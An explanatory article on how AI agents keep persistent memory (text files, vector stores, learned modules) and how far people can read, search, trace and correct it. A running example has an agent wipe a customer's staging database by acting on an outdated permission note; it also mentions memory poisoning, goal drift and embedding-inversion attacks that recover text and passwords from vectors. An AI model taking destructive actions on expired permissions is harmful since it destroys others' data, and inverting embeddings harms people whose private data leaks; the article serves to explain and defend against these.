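# Legibility of AI agent memory: text notes, vector stores and learned modules

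## What does an AI agent remember, and when is its memory legible?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a search function. People use agents to write software, answer customers and keep calendars, and such work can run for weeks. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers add persistent memory, which is whatever the agent keeps after a session ends and can use in a later one. This memory may be a folder of notes, a database or a change to the model itself. These forms differ greatly in legibility, which is how far a person can read, search, trace and correct what the agent retains.

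Language models forget conversations because ordinary use doesn't change their weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn incoming text into outgoing text. Anything else that influences an answer has to be in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has developers send the full conversation history with each request by default. During a chat, the software resends the transcript with each new message, a little longer each time. When it stops sending the transcript, nothing of the conversation remains in the model.

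In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase without memory. Every Monday it relearns the directory layout, then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A bigger context window helps for a while, but the computation required grows steeply with length, and models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from its ends. Du reports that task completion on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on one another across sessions, dropped from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long context window replaced an active memory.

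Persistent memory can also change what an agent does while its weights stay frozen. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines two such agents, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which save experience from earlier tasks and reuse it as guidance. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that an agent that resets after every task can be considered well behaved if its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorized. Once old records can shape or authorize new actions, checking the current prompt is no longer enough, because the problem may be in a summary written months ago.

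This matters for safety because what an agent retains after testing may change its aims. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for cases where biases that build up in memory carry an agent's behaviour away from its original instructions.

Suppose a coding agent works for a small software company that has a staging database, a stand-in for the real one where developers test changes before release. In March a developer mentions that nobody keeps anything important there, and the agent notes that "the staging database can be wiped without asking". This is true until June, when a customer starts using the database for its own trial and loads data that it has nowhere else. Nobody tells the agent. If it acts on the note the next time someone asks for a clean test environment, it will destroy the customer's data.

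### The loop of writing, storing, retrieving and using

An agent writes a memory, a system stores it, a later session retrieves it, and the model uses it. Du describes this loop with two equations.

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, xₜ is the input at step t (say, the request for a clean test environment), Mₜ is everything in memory, and R is the operation that reads the relevant part of it. The model, π, combines the input and what R reads with the current goals gₜ to produce an action aₜ. In the second equation, the update operation U takes the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's feedback oₜ and any reward signal rₜ, and produces the memory for the next step.

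Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe writing to memory as extracting what may be useful later instead of saving the whole history word for word. This selection can lose useful context. The staging note left out the developer's reason, that nobody keeps anything important there, which would at least have told a later reader what to check. Du distinguishes systems that select by fixed rules, such as a summary every so many turns, from those in which the model itself calls memory tools and those that learn what to keep through training.

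In Du's account, a well-designed U not only stores memories but also summarizes them, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries, and each of these steps can go wrong. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and repeatedly compresses its history. The instruction "never call the production database directly", given once on the first day, tends to drop out by the third round of summaries, although it still matters. The result is the wrong command on the wrong database, as in the staging case, where the agent's memory kept a permission that had expired.

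Agents use retrieval because a large memory either does not fit in the context window or leaves too little room for anything else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the beginning of its notes index when a session starts and reads the other files on demand. Whether the agent retrieves the staging note in June therefore depends on the index, the wording of the request and whether the model searches for it.

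In the use step, the retrieved material joins the user's request in the context window, and the model generates its next action. Nothing forces the model to follow that material. Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes and instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. So a developer who adds "ask before touching staging" but leaves the old, conflicting note in place may change the agent's behavior very little.

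Suppose the agent acts on its belief that the staging database is safe to wipe. It wipes the database in April, when this is still harmless, and records that the wipe went well. The belief now has a second record supporting it, which the agent itself wrote. Du notes that a single bad write can pollute a store for many steps afterwards.

### Three formats

Text memory is ordinary written language, usually stored in files. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement with a running core summary, a list of separate facts, and a dated log of events. The system copies selected parts of these into the prompt. A person can open any of it in a text editor, but somebody or something has to prune the summary and the lists to keep them short.

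A second format keeps the text but indexes it by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a vector store is a database that finds stored items by comparing embeddings. When a request comes in, the system computes its embedding, finds the nearest stored ones and pastes the corresponding texts into the prompt. The model still receives text, but the embeddings determine which text. Du observes that such stores scale easily to millions of records but lose the relations between them, so a search can find the record most similar to a query but not which event caused another.

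The remaining format, parametric memory, stores information as numbers in a model's weights or in a trained add-on to them, so it contains no sentences. Further training or a targeted edit adjusts these numbers until the model can state a fact without looking it up. Huang and colleagues warn that such changes take a lot of computation and can distort what the model had learned before. A related format, latent memory, consists of internal vectors, rather than words, that the model reads directly. These vectors are normally lost when a request ends, unless the system saves them. Hu and colleagues count the low readability of latent memory as a strength because it protects sensitive information, but it also prevents the people responsible for the agent from reading the memory.

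The staging belief looks quite different in each format. The embedding shown here is invented, and real ones are far longer.

| Format | What the system keeps | What a person finds on opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | "The staging database can be wiped without asking" | The sentence |
| Vector store | The same sentence, with an embedding such as [0.018, −0.224, 0.071, …] | The sentence, and numbers with no evident meaning |
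| Learned module or weights | Changes to many numbers, which make the model likelier to wipe the database without asking | Numbers only, with no entry for the belief |

Few real systems fit in one row of this table. Du calls hybrid stores the norm in production and cites MemGPT, which combines text in the context window with a searchable database and a vector-indexed archive. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies fourteen designs, six of which use more than one kind of database or index. Even Mem0, which uses a single database, keeps facts in plain language inside a vector store. Mixing formats creates more copies of the same information, so the staging belief may exist as the original note, an embedding of that note, and half a line in a monthly summary. The last two are derived memory (summaries, extracted facts or embeddings that a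 system produced from earlier material), and they can remain after the note is gone.

### Four tests of legibility

Surveys of the field tend to rank whole formats. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates memory outside the model as having the strongest support for provenance (the record of which sources a memory came from, and who or what wrote it), permissions and deletion logs. It rates memory inside the model as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion. This ranking is right about what each format permits, but a particular system may not deliver it. Many text files, for example, have no record of their origin. Developers have also put more effort into accumulating and retrieving agents' persistent state than into governing it, recovering from errors in it or giving it up, according to Ding and colleagues, who coded 435 works on the subject.

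It is more useful to ask what a person can actually do with the memory of a given agent. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, took this approach to agents as a whole and split auditability into five properties, among them whether an investigator can recover what the agent did and whether the evidence is intact. For memory, four questions cover most of the ground:

- Can a person read everything the agent has retained?
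- Can a person find what bears on a given question?
- Can a person trace which memory affected an action?
- Can a person correct an item so that the correction holds?

The reading test is hard to pass because it covers everything the agent retains. An agent with a folder of notes and a small trained add-on fails, however clear the notes are, because some of what it retains is in the add-on. Having too many notes, such as forty thousand, has much the same effect because nobody will read them all.

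Searching an agent's memory is easy for someone who already suspects the answer. A search for "staging" finds the March note, but it misses a summary that reads "test environments are disposable", which would permit the same wipe. Search also doesn't help a manager with a less specific but more important question, such as which of the agent's permissions have expired.

After a customer's data is lost, an engineer may want to know whether the March note led the agent to act as it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that stale or poisoned memories can shape an agent's actions without ever appearing as evidence for them. The engineer needs a record linking the action to the note, and another linking the note to the March conversation it came from. If the system didn't record these links at the time, the engineer can't recover them by reading the folder of notes later.

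Of the four, correction is nearly the simplest in a single text file, where it means opening the file and changing a line. Making the correction last is harder. If the monthly summary still contains the old belief, the agent can pick it up from there or write it back into its notes when it next tidies them. Zhou and colleagues tested how memory systems handle changing facts and found that popular fact-extraction tools and append-only stores, which add entries without altering old ones, were poor at replacing a specific item. Systems that did not manage their entries' life cycle kept returning outdated facts.

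These tests apply to different parts of the loop, and a system can be legible at one part and opaque at another. An engineer may be able to see what the memory contains without knowing which items the system retrieved for a given session, or whether those items changed what the agent did. For example, anyone with access can read the staging note, but the note doesn't show whether it was in the context window on the day of the wipe. A log can show that. Claude Code, for instance, lets users record which instruction files it loads, when and why. With a vector store, the log might show that the note was retrieved, but the engineer might still not understand why, because the system selects notes by comparing two long lists of numbers.

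Even if the log confirms that the model was given the note, the model might have wiped the database without it, because the request implied it or because its training data contained many staging databases that people wipe freely. A trace shows what the model was given, but finding out whether the note affected its decision takes a separate experiment. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that with text-like memory one can trace an agent's decisions back to concrete memory units. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran such experiments by corrupting agents' stored experience and checking whether performance changed. Corrupting full records of past tasks usually hurt performance, but corrupting condensed lessons, which are probably the easiest notes for a person to read, often made little difference, even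 when the agent had nothing else to rely on. Many of those lessons were vague, so a blunt permission like the staging note may well have more influence, but reading the note isn't enough to find out.

Engineers can also get good evidence about the effect of a memory that none of them can read. If they can detach a trained add-on from a model, they can run the same request many times with and without it and count how often the agent wipes the database in each case.

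## How does memory kept as text files work?

An agent with text memory usually has a folder of notes that it reads and edits itself. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea of letting a model manage its own notes, using a design based on operating systems. A computer has a small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk, and its operating system moves data between the two so that programs seem to have more main memory than the machine contains. In MemGPT, the context window serves as main memory and external databases serve as the disk. The model moves data between them by writing function calls, which are short structured commands that ordinary software carries out.

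MemGPT's prompt begins with fixed instructions on how to use the memory. The working context follows, a block of free text with a maximum size that holds key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The model can change this block only through function calls. The rest of the prompt is a queue of recent messages that starts with a summary of older ones. When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the software drops perhaps half of the queue and writes a new summary from the old summary and the dropped messages.

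The dropped messages stay in recall storage, a database of the whole conversation that the model can search. Another database, archival storage, stores texts of any length and retrieves them by comparing embeddings. MemGPT therefore combined text notes with a vector store from the start, and someone who read only the working context would have seen a small part of the information available to the agent.

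Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% with MemGPT. MemGPT could search the full record and the plain model could not, so the result is better evidence for keeping the original conversation than for letting a model edit its own notes. In a separate test on Wikipedia articles, the model often stopped before it had gone through all the search results, so it could miss an article that was in the archive.

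### From memory blocks to a git repository

Letta, the agent framework that succeeded MemGPT, turned the working context into memory blocks. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, each block has a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself) and a character limit. A block labelled "human", for instance, might contain the user's name, job and preference for short answers. Letta stores the blocks in a database and puts all of them at the start of the agent's prompt, each between tags and with a count of the characters used. The agent can edit a block with memory tools unless a developer has made it read-only, and developers can read or overwrite any block through Letta's API.

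Blocks are unusually easy to trace because everything in them is in the context window on every turn, so nobody has to check whether the agent retrieved a given line. Several agents can also share a block, so one correction reaches them all. However, changing a block's value this way replaces the whole text, and if two writers change it at the same time, the last write overwrites the other. An engineer who fixes the staging line while the agent is rewriting the same block may lose the fix.

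Letta has since moved to files. Its earlier memory tools allowed only a few operations, whereas an agent with a real folder can use everything it knows about working in a terminal, including writing scripts and starting subagents (further model sessions that work on a part of the job). That is the reason Letta gave when it announced the change. The current system, MemFS, keeps an agent's memory in a git repository. Git is a program that developers use to track versions of files, and it saves each change as a commit, with a time, an author and a short message. The files are in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. If the staging note were in MemFS, its file might look like this:

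```
---
name: environments
description: "Servers and databases, and what I may do with each."
---
- Production: read-only access
- The staging database can be wiped without asking
```

The lines between the dashes, called frontmatter, give the file a name and a description, which help the agent decide whether to open it.

The file's location determines whether the model sees it automatically. According to Letta's *MemFS*, files at the top level of the repository go into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context window) on every turn. A folder with its own index file, named MEMORY.md, stays out of the prompt until the agent opens it, but the top-level index lists such folders so the agent knows they exist. If the staging note were moved from the top level to a folder of this kind called "reference", its text would stay the same, but the agent would no longer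 see it on every turn.

This rule changed during 2026. An earlier version of Letta's *MemFS*, from July, loaded the files in a folder called "system" on every turn, and older agents still use that layout. Someone who opens an agent's repository has to know which layout it follows to tell which notes the system always loads.

Users can add to the memory with a "/remember" command, though the agent decides where the lesson goes. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* also describes background subagents that review recent conversations and update the files while the main agent works. People can check the results in the desktop app's viewer or in the folder itself, and they can review past changes in the commits. MemFS has no vector index by default, so agents find notes with ordinary file searches. Users can install one, however, and Letta's cloud service offers vector search over past messages, which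 are separate from the notes. The successor to MemGPT can still combine text files with vector search, but people can now read more of its memory.

### Who writes the files, and what the model sees unasked

Other developers have built similar systems. Claude Code has instruction files named CLAUDE.md, written mostly by people, and automatic notes, which Claude writes for itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents file commands that Claude can request in agents that developers build themselves. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a shared format for instructions to coding agents. OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, keeps a dated log for each day and a shorter long-term file, according to its *Memory overview*.

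| Memory | Who writes it | What enters the prompt unasked | Where a user can open and edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta's MemFS | The agent, background subagents, users | Top-level files (in older agents, files in the "system" folder) | The repository folder; the desktop viewer shows what the agent saved |
| Claude Code's CLAUDE.md | People, or Claude at their request | Whole files from the working folder and every folder above it | Any text editor, or the "/memory" command |
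| Claude Code's automatic notes | Claude | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is less | Any text editor, or the "/memory" command |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Claude, through the developer's software | An instruction to look in the memory folder, but no notes | Wherever the developer stores the notes, if users have access |
| AGENTS.md | People, sometimes from an agent's draft | Depends on the coding tool | Any text editor, in the project's own folder |
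| OpenClaw | The agent, a background process, users | The user profile and long-term file; in a fresh session, also the logs for today and yesterday | A settings page, or the workspace folder |

Claude Code's automatic notes fall into four kinds: facts about the user, corrections and approved approaches, project decisions and deadlines, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. Claude skips whatever it can work out from the code. Each note gets its own file and a line in an index. If the index exceeds its limit, the write still succeeds, but Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to shorten the index, because the next session will not load the excess. Anthropic states that these notes stay on one machine, so two developers on the same project can have agents with different memories. The staging note, for example, might exist on only one of their laptops.

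CLAUDE.md files are easier to share but come from more places. A company can install one for all its staff, a project can have several, and any of them can import further files, up to four steps deep. The command "/context all" lists the files that Claude Code loaded at launch.

AGENTS.md files are closer to standing instructions than to memories, but they reach the model in the same way. The format has no required fields. A large project can have one file per folder (OpenAI's main repository had 88 at one count), and the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence. OpenAI has handed the format to a foundation that several AI companies support. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) cautions that wide adoption is not evidence that such files work.

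An agent may not read a memory file even when the file is present. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above. A private file of personal preferences, CLAUDE.local.md, also counts for this check. If a project's AGENTS.md contains the rule "ask before wiping staging", a developer who adds a private file with a note about formatting will unintentionally stop Claude Code from reading that rule, while colleagues' agents continue to follow it. Anthropic documents this behavior and offers a setting that loads both files, but a person reading either file couldn't tell that this would happen.

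OpenClaw adds a selection step between the daily log and the long-term file. Shortly before the software condenses a long conversation into a summary, it gives the agent a silent turn to save important context, when it can only add to the day's log. Later, a background process, again called dreaming, scores items partly by how often the agent has recalled them and for how many different queries. It moves qualifying items into MEMORY.md and writes a report for people to review. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* states that MEMORY.md is for the user's private main session, not group chats. The same assistant could therefore act on the staging note in private but have no access to it in the team's channel.

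### One note, from conversation to prompt

Anthropic's memory tool is a good example because every step is visible. Its documentation specifies six commands: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. Claude requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out on whatever storage it uses, so the "files" may be entries in a database.

In March, the coding agent begins a session by viewing its memory folder, because Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to do so. It finds a file called environments.md:

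```
# Environments
- Production: read-only access
- Staging: same tables as production
```

A developer then mentions that nobody keeps anything important in staging, and the agent decides that this is worth keeping. It produces this tool call:

```
{
  "command": "insert",
  "path": "/memories/environments.md",
  "insert_line": 3,
  "insert_text": "- The staging database can be wiped without asking\n"
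}
```

So far nothing has changed on disk. The application should first check that the path lies inside the memory folder, since otherwise a faulty or malicious request could alter other files. It then inserts the text after line 3 and reports to the model that it has edited the file, which now contains:

```
# Environments
- Production: read-only access
- Staging: same tables as production
- The staging database can be wiped without asking
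```

The new line has no date, author or reason. An application could add these, but the tool doesn't require them. OpenClaw has better advice for notes that affect what an agent may do, which is to record when the permission applies, what ends it and who authorized it. The agent might then have written "Staging can be wiped without asking while no customer uses it (database owner, 4 March)", and in June it could have checked whether that condition still held.

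When someone asks for a clean test environment in June, the prompt contains the application's own instructions, the description of the memory tool, the automatic instruction to look in the folder, and the request. The staging note isn't there yet. The model asks to view the folder and receives a list of file names and sizes. It has to judge from the name "environments.md" that the file is relevant. If it opens the file, the application returns the text with line numbers:

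```
Here's the content of /memories/environments.md with line numbers:
     1	# Environments
     2	- Production: read-only access
     3	- Staging: same tables as production
     4	- The staging database can be wiped without asking
```

The permission enters the context window only at this point. If the agent had used MemFS with the note in a top-level file, the sentence would have been in the prompt before the model did anything. With Claude Code's automatic notes, the prompt would have contained a one-line index entry, which might or might not have repeated the permission.

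How much such a tool helps agents is less clear than how it works. In Anthropic's internal test on search tasks, combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window, improved performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the notes.

### Text files on the four tests

Each note is easy to read, but the notes may not contain everything the agent has retained. OpenClaw keeps everything on disk, and in that sense its documentation is right that "there is no hidden state", but some of it is in a database and not in Markdown. That database contains conversation transcripts, the search index and the state that dreaming uses to choose what becomes permanent. If a user turns on indexing of past sessions, the agent's memory search can also return passages from the transcripts, which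 a person would not see even by reading every Markdown file in the workspace.

The files can also differ from what the model receives. When OpenClaw's MEMORY.md grows too long, the software shortens the copy in the prompt but leaves the file intact. Claude Code removes certain comments from CLAUDE.md before the model sees the file, so that maintainers can leave notes for one another. Those comments might include the reason for a rule, which the model would not see unless it opened the file itself. Both programs offer commands that help users check for these differences. OpenClaw's shows the size of each file beside the size of the copy in the prompt. Large collections of notes also tend to decay as they grow.

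People can search the files for exact words, but agents that search by file name and description depend on how well they labelled their notes. *Agent memory as a file format*, an essay by a developer, reports that agents following links between notes often miss relevant pages because the titles don't look promising. The essay proposes Markdown pages with an optional vector index beside them. The readable text remains the only original, so users can delete and rebuild the index without losing any memory. The report of missed pages is based on one developer's experience, not a measurement, but the staging example shows how the problem could arise, since the agent probably wouldn't have opened the file in June if it had been called "misc.md".

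Files are weakest at tracing, since neither a file nor its git history shows which sessions opened it. This matters little for a file that goes into every prompt, because an engineer can look up the version that was current on the day of the wipe. If the agent opens a file only on demand, the engineer needs a log of the session to see whether the agent read it.

The quality of that log varies. With Anthropic's memory tool, every read passes through the developer's application, which can record the path, the time and the exact text returned. Claude Code displays messages such as "Recalled 2 memories" as Claude works, and Anthropic describes its logging feature for loaded files as covering instruction and rule files. The session transcript would help, but Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period and keeps the notes. An engineer investigating in June might find the staging note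 intact but no record of the March conversation that led to it.

Tracing is even harder when agents work through a shell. Letta presents it as an advantage that an agent can loop over all its memory folders or write a script to process them. A single such command might open forty notes, and the engineer would have to work out from the command and its output which ones reached the model. Writes through a shell are also hard to trace. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* says that the software doesn't fully track changes made by shell commands or outside programs, and for its main memory files the software records only the latest write it tracked.

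A person can edit a text file without the agent's cooperation, but the edit may need a further step to take effect everywhere. In MemFS, for example, a correction reaches the agent's other computers only after someone commits it and pushes it to the hosted repository. The memory tool's replace command requires the old text to match exactly and occur only once in the file. If the text appears twice, the application should refuse the edit and report the line numbers, which alerts the agent to the second copy.

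Editing a memory file by hand can stop OpenClaw from loading it automatically. OpenClaw keeps a trust record for MEMORY.md that includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If an engineer corrects the staging line in an outside editor, the contents no longer match the hash. The next time the agent changes the file with its usual tools, OpenClaw marks the file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically, and later changes by the agent don't lift the mark. The check is useful because an attacker could tamper with the file in the same way. But an engineer who removes one bad permission also ends up removing every other long-term note from the agent's prompt, including any that told it to ask before deleting data. OpenClaw reports the exclusion in a log and in a diagnostic command, but the engineer has to know to look there.

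## How do vector stores work, and can an embedding be read?

An agent that looks for notes by file name may never open the staging permission note if the file is poorly named. A vector store avoids this problem by using embeddings to compare the meaning of a request with the meaning of each note.

### From a sentence to a search result

A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers. Developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as questions and the passages that answer them, so that related texts get similar lists. The list has the same length whether the text is three words or several pages. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) uses a model called bge-m3, which produces 1,024 numbers for a text of up to 8,192 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process). At four bytes per number, the embedding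 of the 48-character sentence "The staging database can be wiped without asking" takes up about 4,100 bytes.

To compare two embeddings, the database treats each one as an arrow in a space with 1,024 dimensions and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the request, d is the embedding of a stored note, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, so the division is unnecessary and the similarity is the sum of the products.

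In a top-k search, the database returns the k notes with the highest similarity. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the search returns k notes even when none is relevant. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the request together with each candidate text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the first search returns perhaps 50 texts and the reranker keeps the best three or five.

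An exact search compares the request with every stored embedding. With a million notes and 1,024 numbers per note, that takes about a billion multiplications per request. Large stores therefore often use an approximate index, which checks only some of the notes. One kind of index sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters closest to the request. Another links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the request. Both are much faster than an exact search but sometimes miss the closest note, for instance because it lies just inside a cluster that the search skipped.

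With an approximate index, a note can be the best match for a request and still not reach the agent. An engineer who suspects this can run an exact search for the same request and compare the results. An agent with a few thousand notes has little need for an approximate index.

### A search that returns the outdated note

Suppose that in June someone adds a correction to the coding agent's memory: "A customer is using staging, so ask before wiping it." The March note is still there. A colleague then asks the agent for a clean test environment. The embeddings below are invented and have only three numbers each, but the calculation is the same as for real ones. Each embedding has length 1.

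| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The request for a clean test environment | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| Outdated note: staging can be wiped without asking | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Correction: a customer is using staging, so ask first | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.768 + 0.168 + 0 = 0.936 |
| Unrelated note: production is read-only | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0 + 0 = 0.48 |

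A top-1 search returns the outdated note, and the agent never sees the correction. A top-2 search returns both, and the model has to work out which is current, which is hard if neither has a date. Setting a minimum score doesn't necessarily help. A minimum of 0.9 still returns both notes, while 0.95 returns only the outdated one.

The search was working correctly when it returned the outdated note. Cosine similarity roughly measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not which one is true or more recent. Both notes are about wiping the staging database, so both score highly, and small differences in wording determine their order. In this example, the request's vector is about 16 degrees from the outdated note's and 21 degrees from the correction's. If a different phrasing turned the request's vector just over two degrees towards the correction's, the search would return the correction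 instead.

Replacing the embedding model can also change the order. Raelijohn and colleagues cite a comparison in which different embedding models often retrieved largely different sets of ten documents from the same collection. A company that upgrades its embedding model has to recompute all its embeddings, because those from different models aren't comparable. The agent may then recall different notes even though nobody has edited any.

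### How Mem0 decides what to keep

Similarity search can also affect what an agent stores. One example is Mem0, a widely used memory system whose developers have published two quite different designs. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original. After each exchange, a language model receives the two latest messages, a summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages, and extracts facts that seem worth keeping. For each fact, a vector search finds the ten most similar stored memories. The language model reads the fact alongside these memories and chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

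Suppose someone tells the agent in June that a customer has started a trial on staging. The model might extract "A customer is using the staging database for a trial", and the search would probably find the March note. If the model detects the conflict, it can delete the permission. But the new fact doesn't mention wiping anything, so the model might add it as a separate memory and leave the permission in place. The permission is gone only if the search finds the old note and the model detects that it is out of date.

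Mem0 replaced this design in April 2026. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and deletions sometimes removed information that would have been useful later. The new design only adds records. A single language model call extracts the facts, and each is stored as a separate record. When a fact changes, the store keeps both the old and new versions.

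Descriptions of Mem0 don't always reflect this change. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, August 2026), which presents a competing system, still criticized Mem0 for overwriting old values and losing the history of corrections. This is a fair objection to the 2025 design, which Mem0 dropped for similar reasons. The current version has the opposite problem, because it always keeps the outdated staging note and the search has to rank the correction above it.

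The ranking has also become more complicated. Mem0 now scores memories on similarity of meaning, matching keywords and matching entities such as people or places, then combines the three results into one score. Mem0 warns that these scores differ from the old cosine similarities, so developers have to retune any application that uses a minimum score. On the hosted service, every project gets the new algorithm automatically, according to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide. The rules for ranking an agent's memories could therefore change without any action by the company using the service.

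Mem0 also describes a feature that gives recently used memories a small boost in the ranking and gradually lowers unused ones. This makes sense for most facts, but it could favour the outdated permission. If the agent retrieved that note every week in the spring, the note would have an advantage over a correction that no search had returned yet. In the example above, a boost of 0.03 would keep the outdated note first even for some requests slightly closer to the correction.

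Mem0's new design raised its score on questions about updated knowledge from 79.5 to 93.6 on LongMemEval, a test of memory over many conversations. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, it scored only 35.7 for resolving contradictions at a million tokens, its lowest result among ten categories. Mem0 explains that similar content recurs in the longest histories, and the system can't always pick the correct memory from the close matches.

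### Why did this note come back?

In both versions of Mem0, as in most vector memories, each item is a sentence stored with its embedding, so a person with access to the database can usually list and read the items like notes in a folder. It is much harder to tell why the search returned one item and not another.

Anyone can check the calculation in the staging example. The first number favours the correction (0.768 against 0.48), and the second favours the outdated note (0.48 against 0.168) by a slightly larger margin. The second number therefore decided the search, but nobody knows what it stands for. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of such numbers, which come from the embedding model's training and have no labels. *IMRNNs* (2026) describes the same limitation in standard vector search, where users can't see which aspects of meaning produced a given score.

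Researchers have made some progress in naming these aspects. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of about 8.8 million web passages. This small network learns to rebuild each embedding from a few features in a large dictionary. A language model then read the passages in which each feature was strongest and wrote a short description of the feature, such as "Economic inflation definition and causes". With only these descriptions and the strength of each feature, people could identify the right passage among ten 94% of the time. When asked which of two passages the search had ranked higher, they were right 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

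These are good results, but the features leave out some of the information in the embedding that determines ranking. When Park and colleagues ran searches with the rebuilt embeddings instead of the originals, one standard measure of ranking quality fell by about a fifth. The missing information probably matters most when two notes have embeddings that are close together, as in the staging example, because a feature described as "test databases" would apply to both.

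Descriptions can also be too broad to explain much. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined a search that matched a question about Marx's theory of profit with a passage on surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder explained the match with features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", which would fit thousands of passages. Their own method estimates the embeddings of a summary, a statement of purpose, and questions and answers about the passage, then looks for features in those as well. It found "Surplus value and capitalist profit". To check that such features influenced the score, Cai and colleagues removed them from the original embedding. The similarity fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell further than when they removed the ordinary autoencoder's features.

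Few companies are likely to have a tool like this for their agent's memory. They can still record the exact request, the version of the embedding model and the scores of the leading candidates, including those that narrowly missed being returned. If they logged only the returned note, an engineer could see that the agent saw the staging permission, but not that the correction was also in the store and came second by 0.024. With the full record, the engineer could rephrase the request and check whether the order changed. This is a crude way to investigate a ranking, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret the embeddings.

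### What an embedding reveals on its own

Sometimes an embedding is available without its text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted databases that receive only embeddings, while the customer keeps the texts. Someone may also steal a copy of the vectors alone, or a vector may stay on disk after its note has been deleted. Developers have often assumed that embeddings are safe to share because people can't read them.

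Morris and colleagues showed that this assumption was wrong. Their method, vec2text, reconstructs a text from its embedding, a process called embedding inversion. A trained model guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, and revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer together. In its best setting, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words each). With an OpenAI embedding model of that time, it recovered 61% of passages of about that length but only 8% of those of about 81 tokens. On short extracts from clinical notes containing invented patient names, it recovered 89% of the full names.

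Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments and got similar results, including the steep decline with length. They also recovered some passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Later methods need less preparation or less information. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted information from embeddings without knowing which model had produced them. They trained a network to translate the unknown embeddings into those of a known model, and could then infer details such as the topics of company emails. Most of their translators were trained on a million embeddings of each kind, so the attack would be much harder for someone who had stolen only a few vectors. On medical records, the translated embedding matched the right record every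 time for some pairs of models, but only 1% of the time for one pair. The inversion method in *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training, and the one in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) doesn't have to keep computing embeddings of its guesses.

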